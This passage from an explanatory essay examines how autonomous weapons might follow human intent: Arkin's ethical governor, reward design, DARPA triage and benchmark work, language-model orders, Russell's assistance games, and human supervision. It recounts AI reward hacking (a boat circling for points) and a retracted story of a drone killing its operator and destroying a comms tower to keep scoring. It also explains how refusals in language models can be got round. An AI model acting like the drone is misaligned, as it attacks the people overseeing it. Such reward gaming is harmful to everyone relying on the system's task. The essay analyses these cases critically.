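2. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires attacks on this kind of target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
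5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even that harm is too great, it blocks the attack.

Some prohibitions apply to only one mission. Those from the law of war stay in the machine permanently, and changing them requires special two-key permission.

Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated drone whose basic software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected cultural landmarks, which included the cemetery. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital and a crowded block of flats, with a taxi parked nearby. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

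The governor accepted that risk because it uses a table to determine how much harm to civilians or their property is allowed. People first rate the military need to destroy a target from 1 to 5. The table permits no such harm at level 1, a little at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a great deal at level 5. The team called these values hypothetical. Whoever picks the level has already made much of the proportionality judgement, and the governor only looks up the result. In the prototype, no estimate of civilian harm is too high for a level 5 target, although the ban on damaging hospitals still applies.

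The tests show that software can apply such rules consistently when its facts are right, but not that a real drone would have the right facts. The team called accurate target recognition a major assumption of its work. A governor that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will permit an attack on the bus even if it applies every rule correctly.

Arkin's design lets an operator override the governor. He told Paul Hyman, a technology writer, that military lawyers would then receive a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He also said he had handed in the project and got "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon.

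### Whether a machine could behave better than a soldier

Arkin argues more broadly that machines might one day obey the law of war better than people do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that approaches a checkpoint because waiting could cost him his life. A robot has no life to lose, so its designers can let it wait and risk being destroyed to avoid killing civilians. It could also record what the soldiers around it did. According to *Warfare*, research suggests that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

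The argument about waiting applies to an expendable robot at a checkpoint, but not to a Patriot battery or a ship's gun, because the people the weapon protects would bear the risk of waiting. The survey figures are a good reason to doubt soldiers but are not evidence about machines.

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, thought Arkin had assumed that the hard part was already solved. No sensor could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, especially when the fighters wore no uniform. The law doesn't give programmers a usable definition either, because it describes civilians mostly as people who are not combatants. There is also no common unit for weighing civilian deaths against the destruction of a convoy. Sharkey objected to Arkin's vocabulary as well. Arkin gave one later prototype a variable called "guilt", which rises when an attack does more harm than the system had estimated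 and progressively switches its weapons off. The mechanism may be a sensible safeguard, but the name implies that the machine feels remorse.

Peter Asaro, the philosopher who also argued from dignity, objects that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation in each situation, a view he shares with Suchman. He adds that someone must be accountable for the interpretation, much as a court is when it applies a statute. If he is right, even a governor with perfect information would not be complying with the law, only producing the outputs its programmers expected the law to require.

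Arkin replied that the machine only had to do better than soldiers actually do, not be perfect. He proposed using such machines for narrow jobs, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. He granted that the technology was not ready, and he supported a moratorium until somebody could show that it was.

This addresses much of Sharkey's case but little of Asaro's, since a lower death toll won't persuade someone who thinks the law requires human judgement. Nobody has put a governed robot and a trained soldier through the same realistic situations and counted the mistakes. Even then, an average would hide the fact that one soldier's misreading of a scene is limited to that soldier, while a mistake in a governor's rules would be present in every machine that used them.

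### Points instead of rules

When programmers can recognise success but cannot write down how to achieve it, they use a reward function, a formula that gives a program points based on what happens. In reinforcement learning, the program tries many actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the actions that earned points more likely.

Reward misspecification occurs when the scoring formula rewards something other than what people want. The program still learns to earn the points. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled it, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

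A program can learn the wrong goal even when its reward formula is correct. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a game in which it was rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It jumped over the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it had learned to go right, which had earned exactly as many points in training as getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

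The skill matters because a program that is just bad at its task isn't misaligned, and neither is a missile whose motor fails. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, gives the example of a chess program that tries to win but loses to mediocre players. Dung also holds that the reward function determines the goals of a reinforcement learning system. That fits the boat but not the program that ran past the coin, whose goal came from both the reward function and the layout of the levels.

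Both problems could stay hidden in a weapon until it met conditions unlike those it was trained in, as with a classifier that has learned to recognise mud instead of tanks.

The obvious fix is to subtract points for harm, but then someone has to decide how much each harm counts against other goals. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated autonomous weapon that weighs protecting its own side's forces against proportionality, and it calls the trade-off between them obvious. If the points are simply added, a large enough gain in one can outweigh any loss in the other. Rules have an advantage over points here, because no gain can override Arkin's prohibitions.

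### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final approval. By his account, the drone killed the operator when he refused permission. After trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published Hamilton's remarks in a report, and newspapers around the world repeated them.

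No such simulation took place, as far as anyone has been able to establish. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* reports that Hamilton told the society he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical case from outside the military. He said the air force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An air force spokeswoman also denied that there had been any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the fact-checkers could not find out where the thought experiment came from. They could not verify every simulation the air force might have run, but they found no evidence for this one.

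People still repeat Hamilton's story about the communication tower despite its correction. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, includes among harms already happening the claim that "military simulations suggest drones may disable communication links" that block a mission. It gives no source, and the claim closely resembles Hamilton's story, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

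If the story is read as a thought experiment, its arithmetic is sound. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys and finds 100 sites, but the operator forbids attacks on 30 of them.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Kills the operator, small penalty | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
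| Kills the operator, large penalty | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Destroys the tower | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A large enough penalty protects the operator, but attacking the tower would still be the best way to score. The trainers would have to anticipate every such tactic.

The story also depends on choices that a designer need not make. Killing the operator helps the drone only if silence counts as permission to fire, since a dead operator can't give fresh approval. The War Zone asked why the imagined designers would deduct points for attacks on their own side instead of blocking such attacks entirely, for example by fencing off the area on the drone's map. A program would learn to attack the operator or the tower only if its simulation included them as targets it could hit.

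### Imitating people who make hard decisions

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began In the Moment, a programme on software for decisions about which capable people disagree. Developers normally test software against right answers, but the programme's manager, Matt Turek, said this doesn't work when people don't agree on what the right answer is (DARPA, 2022). The programme therefore measures how closely the software's decisions match those of a trusted human.

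Its first subject was medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of test scenarios. Each has a background story, a question and several possible decisions, labelled as high or low on an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the casualties include a thief and a person who tried to stop him. A language model set to weigh "moral desert" heavily treated the second person first because it rated him higher on moral merit. Without that setting, the model decided differently.

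*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a method in which the language model only rates each option on each attribute. Ordinary arithmetic then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the profile of the person the system is meant to resemble. Suppose a medic scores 0.3 on favouring casualties from her own unit. If treating a comrade first rates 0.9 on that attribute and treating a stranger first rates 0.2, the distances are 0.6 and 0.1, so the system treats the stranger first. An engineer can inspect these numbers more easily than an answer the language model gives directly.

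The programme's evaluation team then tested whether people trust a system that decides as they do. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first made a series of triage decisions, which gave a profile on four attributes:

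- how far the person ranks patients by their responsibility for what happened
- how far the person favours his or her own unit
- how much weight the person gives to his or her own safety
- whether the person searches for more casualties or stays with those already found

The participants then saw decisions by a system aligned with their own profile, an unaligned system, and a system aligned with a very different profile. They rated their trust in each based only on its decisions. When they had to choose between the aligned and unaligned systems, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

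Alignment was weakly correlated with trust (about 0.22), accounting for roughly 5% of the variation. The 85% figure comes from a forced choice, so it shows which system the medics preferred but not whether they would have handed their patients to either. In a separate virtual reality exercise, the profiles predicted some of what people did in a freer, more realistic emergency.

None of this work concerned weapons. When DARPA (2023) announced the research teams, it planned to move from small units to mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to defending computer networks and aims to delegate decisions without a human supervising each one.

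The method would be hard to apply to targeting because officers often can't see the results of their decisions. Medics can describe and compare hard triage cases because they see the patients. An officer who declines to attack often can't know whether he was right, and one who attacks may not learn who was in the building. A profile based on his decisions would include his errors along with his judgement, and it would provide no guidance in situations unlike those he had faced.

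### A benchmark for the commander's intent

DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV, does deal with autonomous weapons. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to handle it, but it isn't building any weapons. DARPA (2024) names seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales, and calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

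Kitware also took part in a DARPA-funded benchmark with the same aim, although the paper on it doesn't mention ASIMOV. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks down five broad principles, such as that a system should be reliable and governable, into 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation. The researchers then sent a simulated quadcopter to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 settings.

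The quadcopter recognised objects well and nearly always accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in the easiest settings, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The conditions they list for engaging a target all concern certainty: enough confidence, several angles of view, and a label that stays the same from frame to frame. None of them mentions bystanders. The software applied only the parts of its designers' intent that they had written down.

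Their score is itself a proxy for good behaviour, and it can rise when a system's behaviour gets worse. Each check has a difficulty between 0 and 100, and a system's score on a group of checks is the lowest difficulty among those it passed. In their worked example, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50. A buyer who looked only at this score would prefer the system after its failure. The failure does show up in a second number, the share of checks passed, which falls from 100% to about 66%.

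### Orders in ordinary language

Commanders have always given their intent in words, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now turn words into instructions for a computer. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition offering up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct many drones, boats and ground vehicles of different makes. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that operators are to give their intent by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to state their desired effects, limits, timing and priorities "through plain language".

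Suppose a commander says, "Watch the bridge until dark and stop any tanks that try to cross, but leave the buses alone." A language model could turn this into a location, an end time, a category of target and an exception, and send each drone its share of the work. It would also have to decide whether "dark" means sunset or an hour later, and whether "stop" means destroy the tanks or block the road. "Any tanks" presumably doesn't include the commander's own, which may be retreating over the same bridge. A human lieutenant would ask about the tanks. A model may do the same, or it may make a likely guess and pass on a list of tasks that doesn't mark it as a guess.

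The system could read its tasks back to the commander before the drones leave. This would catch a wrong end time, but not a word that the commander and the system interpret differently. A commander who hears "tanks" will assume it means enemy tanks, even if the task covers any tank. The drones also can't follow an order that depends on distinctions they can't detect. If their image classifier has no category for buses, an exception for buses has no effect, even if the language model interpreted it correctly.

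The companies involved describe the language model's role as modest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), two of OpenAI's partners included its open model in successful bids. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the model would only translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones or have authority over targets. A diagram in one of the bids placed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory.

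When a program translates a commander's orders, it is hard to separate translation from targeting. If the commander says "the depot north of the river" and there are two, the program chooses the target when it turns the phrase into coordinates, even if it was meant only to translate. Whether this could happen depends on where in the chain the words become coordinates, which the published accounts don't make clear.

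In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but it plans to publish the results only after the competition ends. ExecutiveGov says that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they lightened the operator's workload and worked with many kinds of vehicle. Neither criterion measures how often the machines' tasks matched what the operator meant. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* says speech is unlikely to help much, because swarms have yet to prove dependable in combat and turning a spoken order into coordinated behaviour under jamming is much harder than programming a route.

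Researchers have begun to test how language models handle the law of war when choosing targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models then available to the public. All three sometimes picked civilian objects as targets. Google's Gemini 2.5 did so about 0.9 times per simulation and Meta's Llama 3.1 about 3.5 times. These were general-purpose models in a text game, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the numbers don't predict what a military system would do now. But the gap between the models suggests that swapping one for another could change how a system treats civilians even if the commander's orders stay the same.

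### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks all methods of this kind are mistaken in giving a machine a fixed objective, because people can hardly ever state what they want completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what these are, and it learns about them from what people do.

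He and his colleagues study this mathematically as an "assistance game" between a person who knows what she wants and a machine that has to work it out. One result is that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Let U be the value to the person of an action the machine is considering, negative if she would rather it did nothing. The machine doesn't know U, but it has an estimate of how likely each value is. It can then compare three courses:

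- Act now: the average of U
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask first: the average of the larger of U and 0

The third option is never worse than the other two if the person knows what she wants and asking her has no drawbacks, because she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

In a simple example, a drone is above an enemy rocket launcher parked on a bridge, and an attack would destroy both. The drone's software estimates a 95% chance that the commander doesn't care about the bridge, which would make the attack worth 10, and a 5% chance that he needs the bridge for his own advance, which would make the attack worth −100. Acting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Asking first is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the commander will refuse if he needs the bridge. A better camera would not help, because the software already recognises the launcher and the bridge and is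 missing only information about what the commander wants.

In war, waiting can mean losing the target. If the launcher might drive away while the drone waits for an answer, asking is worth 9.5 multiplied by the chance that the launcher stays. Asking is still better as long as that chance is above about 47%. For a gun defending a ship against a missile seconds away, the chance of still being able to stop the missile after waiting would almost never be that high.

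Without a radio link, the drone can't ask. It can only compare the average value of attacking, 4.5, with the 0 for holding fire, so it attacks, and one time in twenty it destroys a bridge that its own side needed. If its estimate had been 80% instead of 95%, the average would have been −12 and it would have held its fire. With these values, the dividing line is an estimate of about 91%. The drone is therefore following a threshold that people could have written into it beforehand, much like the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor. Russell makes the general point in a paper that doesn't discuss weapons: uncertainty that no further evidence can reduce is equivalent to a fixed average objective. His model therefore differs from the old one only while information about people's wishes keeps reaching the machine.

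His proposal therefore suits a drone that circles for hours with a working link much better than one that finishes its attack under jamming. Even a drone with no link could use one part of the proposal, which is to do nothing by default when the estimate is poor. This default is safe for an attack on a launcher but dangerous for the ship's gun.

Designers must also decide whose preferences the machine should satisfy. Russell's list of open problems includes how a machine should act when it affects more than one person. In an attack, the people on the ground have preferences too, including a strong preference not to be attacked. A weapon designed to give everyone's preferences equal weight would seldom fire, while one designed to satisfy only its commander would do whatever he wanted. Russell has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons.

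### Faithful obedience to an unlawful order

A weapon can do the wrong thing because it failed to capture what its user wanted, or because it captured it perfectly. An attack at sea shows the difference:

| What the commander wants | The weapon does what he wants | The weapon does something else |
|---|---|---|
| To sink a warship, which is lawful | It sinks the warship | It sinks a hospital ship nearby |
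| To sink a hospital ship, which is a crime | It sinks the hospital ship | It follows a decoy and sinks nothing |

Everything in this section so far aims to move weapons from the right-hand column to the left. That saves the hospital ship in the upper row, but it destroys the one in the lower row, where the intent is to sink it. Dung separates the problem of making a system follow intent from the problem of bad intent, treating alignment as a technical matter and leaving open whether a system's designers want something good. The Brookings commentary conflates the two. It warns of machines that obey too well, but its examples are genies who grant the words of a wish and miss the meaning, whereas a weapon that sinks a hospital ship on purpose does what was meant.

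A milder example comes from McVay and colleagues' triage study, in which one attribute is how far a medic favours patients from her own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. If a medic would treat a lightly wounded comrade before a dying stranger, a system perfectly aligned with her would make the same unlawful choice, and she would probably trust it more for doing so.

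Soldiers must refuse an order that is plainly criminal. Sometimes they do, so a commander who plans a massacre has to consider that his soldiers may refuse. He doesn't have to consider this with a weapon that has no such limit. Arkin's governor is the only one of these methods that builds in a refusal, because its prohibitions don't depend on what the operator wants. But the operator can override it, and the lawyers who review the override work for the same state. A government that intends to commit crimes can also leave the prohibitions out.

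Training makes language models refuse some requests. In 2025, John Mavi and colleagues gave eight models prompts that explicitly asked for violations of the law of war, and most of the models refused. Such refusals offer some protection against a commander who states his unlawful intent, but he could avoid them by giving a hospital's coordinates without saying it is a hospital, or by splitting the job into tasks that each look harmless. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it to stop refusing.

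Investigators need to know whether a weapon that sank the hospital ship did so against its commander's wishes. If it did, they should examine its target profile, its training and the decision to use it there. If he wanted the ship sunk, they should investigate him and treat the weapon as evidence. A complete record of his order and of the tasks the software made from it would help them find out, and orders in ordinary language could make such records easier to read. But a commander who has said only "clear the harbour" can claim afterwards that the machine misunderstood him.

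## Limits on place and time, and human supervision

People can also use a weapon that cannot interpret their intent, as long as they confine it to places and times where its mistakes would do little harm. Phalanx, a ship's gun, cannot recognise an airliner, but it can hit only what comes close to the ship, and the crew can leave its automatic mode off until they expect an attack. Such a weapon is easier to engineer than one that interprets orders, but using it requires more of commanders, who have to know what else is in the area and how long that will stay the same.

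Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, describe the basic difficulty as predicting what an autonomous weapon will strike. They propose limiting the weapon, controlling its surroundings, and having humans supervise it. At a workshop in 2019, they and other experts tried combinations of these remedies on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no combination suited every case. Some of the experts thought better technology would one day make most limits unnecessary, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups accepted all three remedies as a minimum.

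### What people can limit

The first limit is on the type of target. A warship or an incoming missile will almost certainly still be a military target in an hour, but a bridge is a lawful target only while it matters to the fighting, and a soldier stops being a lawful target as soon as he surrenders. Boulanin and colleagues therefore doubt that limits on the weapon and its surroundings are enough for weapons aimed at people, and think a person would probably have to supervise or directly control the weapon in every case. Designers can also store a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as hospitals, but the list protects only places that somebody has mapped.

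An army can limit where an autonomous weapon operates by fixing it in one spot, steering it remotely or programming boundaries into it. Programmed boundaries are less dependable for a drone that navigates by satellite, because jamming can leave it with a wrong estimate of its position.

The length of the search matters because the commander's information gets older while the weapon is running. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, since anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. On their view, a commander who activates a weapon for six hours makes a single judgement about distinction and proportionality that has to hold for the whole period.

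The more attacks a weapon can make, the more often it can repeat a mistake. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, while a sentry gun with a faulty target profile can keep firing until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

Armed forces can also keep civilians away. At sea and in the air, they declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they put up fences and signs, as armies have done around minefields. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to reduce the danger of mines to civilians, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. A mine stays active long after anyone maintains the fence, so controlling the surroundings works best when combined with a limit on how long the weapon stays active.

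As a last precaution, designers can add a fail-safe that stops the weapon, sends it home or destroys it if it leaves its area, exceeds its time or malfunctions. The safest response depends on where the weapon is. A drone can destroy itself over the sea without harming anyone, but doing so over a street may kill people below.

### Two minutes at sea and six hours over a town

Suppose a drone's target profile is "a warm, moving object five to ten metres long", which its designers wrote to describe enemy assault boats. The profile also fits some fishing boats, delivery vans and ambulances. The number of civilian objects that will fit it during a search is, on average,

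E = f × (n + r × t)

- f is the share of civilian objects that fit the profile.
- n is the number of civilian objects in the area when the search begins.
- r is the number that enter the area per hour.
- t is the length of the search in hours.

Suppose f is 0.3 in both places. At sea, the crew have checked that the area is empty, so n is 0. A civilian boat enters about once every two hours, so r is 0.5. In the town, 200 vehicles are moving when the search begins and another 300 arrive each hour.

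| Place | Civilian objects that fit in two minutes | Civilian objects that fit in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Town | 63 | 600 |

The same drone, with the same profile, would come across a matching civilian boat in only about one in 200 two-minute searches at sea, but would encounter about 600 matching vehicles in a six-hour search over the town. A short search doesn't make the town safe, because most of the vehicles that match in the first two minutes are already there when the search starts. A long search also undermines the advantage of searching at sea, since a matching boat will probably appear before it ends.

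If the drone carries only one warhead, it can make only one wrong attack. In the town, it would probably attack a civilian vehicle unless enemy vehicles outnumbered the 60 or so civilian ones that fit its target profile.

These figures are invented, and a commander would rarely know the real ones so precisely. He would usually know them better at sea, where radar can show that the surface is clear, than in a town, where buildings hide much of the traffic. Strict limits also make a weapon less effective. An enemy who learns that the drone operates only over open water can keep his boats in harbour, which gives the drone's owners a reason to relax the limits.

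### Approval, supervision and no contact

A person may have to approve each attack, may supervise the weapon with the power to stop it, or may have no contact with it after launch.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each attack | The weapon does not attack | The weapon does not attack, unless its designers let it continue alone |
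| Supervision with a power to stop | The weapon attacks | The weapon attacks, unless a fail-safe stops it |
| No contact after launch | The weapon attacks | Nothing changes |

Requiring an operator to approve each attack is the safest arrangement in theory, because if she is distracted, the weapon misses a target instead of making a wrong attack. This is true only if she examines what she approves. Boulanin and colleagues consider a weapon autonomous in practice if its operator approves every target it proposes.

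If an enemy jams the link to a drone, its operator can no longer approve an attack or stop one. A drone that needs approval is then useless, which is one reason Ukrainian and Russian designers let some drones finish an attack by themselves. But jamming also lets the enemy choose when a drone that can attack without approval goes unsupervised. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for this by narrowing the range of targets and adding a fail-safe. An army that expects jamming should set a weapon's limits as if nobody were going to supervise it.

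Speed weakens human control even when the communications link works. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 9 kilometres away in 30 seconds. If a gunner needs 20 seconds to identify it, the missile is then only 3 kilometres away. Remote supervision adds the link's delay, which can range from milliseconds to minutes.

Large numbers of weapons can also make it impossible for an operator to check every target properly. If ten drones each report one possible target a minute and a proper check takes 20 seconds, one operator can check only three of the ten reports. If the drones need her approval to attack, the other seven targets wait and may escape, so she is under pressure to check less carefully. If the drones attack unless she stops them, they attack those seven without any check.

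The researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whom Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed a formula for how many people a group of robots needs:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is equipment that a vehicle carries, such as a weapon, and the extra person is a safety officer. By this rule, one drone with one weapon needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. This is only a rule of thumb, and better software may reduce the numbers. But the Pentagon's competition is for software that lets one person direct many vehicles, and that person would have to leave most of the watching to machines.

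### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, can engage targets automatically, but in this case people decided to fire.

The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One crew member associated the airliner with a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground. Others reported that it was descending toward the ship. The ship broadcast warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

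The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian code. The inquiry suggested that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

Boulanin and colleagues list the case as an example of under-trust, in which people rely too little on a machine and ignore or override correct information. Aegis did have the correct altitude, but there is little sign that the crew distrusted it. They seem instead to have misread it. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read and compare changing numbers on a small display in the middle of a battle.

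The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made nearly the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong symbol on their screen. A rule to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado. In both cases a person made the final decision, and the weapon still hit an aircraft that nobody would have knowingly attacked.

### Experiments on how people supervise

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first studied this mainly in simulated cockpits. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about four fifths of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about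 a third when its reliability stayed constant, apparently because the consistency had led them to stop checking.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a similar experiment with 80 students in 1999. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, most students followed it, even though other instruments showed that it was wrong.

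In a much larger experiment with a military setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the answers.

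This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator worse at supervising it than no introduction. The experiment doesn't prove that, because the researchers measured what people already knew rather than assigning them different levels of knowledge, and people who know a little may differ in other ways. The participants were also ordinary adults answering a survey. Trained officers have more practice, but they also have less time and may be afraid for their lives.

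In a newer experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of an AI system's predictions. Overall, people gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgement. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction.

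That arrangement would be risky for targeting. A classifier can be confident and wrong, as when it scores the combine harvester as a tank, so a person would never review some of its worst mistakes. A mistaken fact-check is also easier to correct than a mistaken attack.

Taken together, the experiments show that people often give a machine's advice too much or too little weight, depending on the task, the person and the machine's record. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology. This claim is plausible for systems that advise people, but less so for a drone that selects its own target after losing contact with its operator, because nobody is then deciding how much to rely on it.

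Supervision also fails when a person has been idle for too long. After the 2003 shootdowns, a commander of the Patriot forces described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", according to Boulanin and colleagues. They report that people stay more alert when searching for something than when watching a machine do it. They suggest that, where time allows, an operator should choose the target while the machine handles other tasks, such as flying. They also recommend displays that show how reliable each piece of information is, several supervisors with separate duties, and continual training that covers the machine's failures. These measures help little when a missile is seconds away, so stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings then have to make up for weak supervision.

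### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have more than nominal control over a weapon's use of force. A British disarmament group introduced the phrase in 2013, and within a few years it was a central topic in the UN debates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define what this standard requires. They think it isn't enough for a person to be present, since her whole task may be to press a button when a light comes on. They also think it isn't enough for her to cause the attack deliberately if she can't judge what the system can do.

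They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, the process that leads to an action must be able to respond to good reasons for acting differently. A man whose fear of open spaces keeps him indoors while someone outside needs his help may recognise the reason to go out but be unable to act on it. The process must also be the person's own, not the result of something like brainwashing.

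They derive two conditions from this. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can check this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. If there were children at the target, would the system detect them and change its behaviour as the people behind it have reason to want? The system here includes the crew and their displays as well as the weapon. It need not be perfectly reliable, but someone has to decide how reliable is good enough for the purpose.

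To illustrate a failure of tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a British ship's Goalkeeper gun in the Falklands War that classified an Argentine Exocet as friendly because the missile was French. The story is doubtful, since the Royal Navy acquired its Goalkeeper guns only after that war, but it still illustrates a useful distinction. The crew's reason for holding fire would be that an ally had launched the missile, while a computer that recognises only the model would classify an Exocet as friendly no matter who had launched it.

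The second condition, tracing, requires that responsibility for what the system does lead back to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that others might hold them responsible. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still responsible for the crash, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

Once the pilot in the earlier example has fired her heat-seeking missile, the missile by itself fails the tracking condition. It would steer the same way if the hot object were an airliner, or if her commander had just called off the attack. Before launch, however, the pilot is part of the system, and she would hold her fire for either reason. The pilot and missile together come close to meeting the condition when no relevant fact is likely to change during the flight or escape her notice beforehand. This is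 true with one bomber in an empty sky, but not near a busy airport. Limits on place and time therefore partly substitute for an understanding of intent, because they keep the missile out of situations in which following the heat would conflict with the pilot's reasons.

The heat-seeking missile meets the tracing condition more easily than a weapon with a trained classifier. A trained pilot knows that the missile's seeker follows only heat, and she can be held responsible if she fires with an airliner in view. But a classifier may have learned a rule that neither the weapon's engineers nor its users know about.

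The Vincennes shootdown met only one of these two conditions. The captain was responsible for the order to fire and knew what his missiles would do. But although he had every reason to spare an airliner, the reports he received did not let him distinguish this one from an attacker, so he made the decision without meaningful control.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

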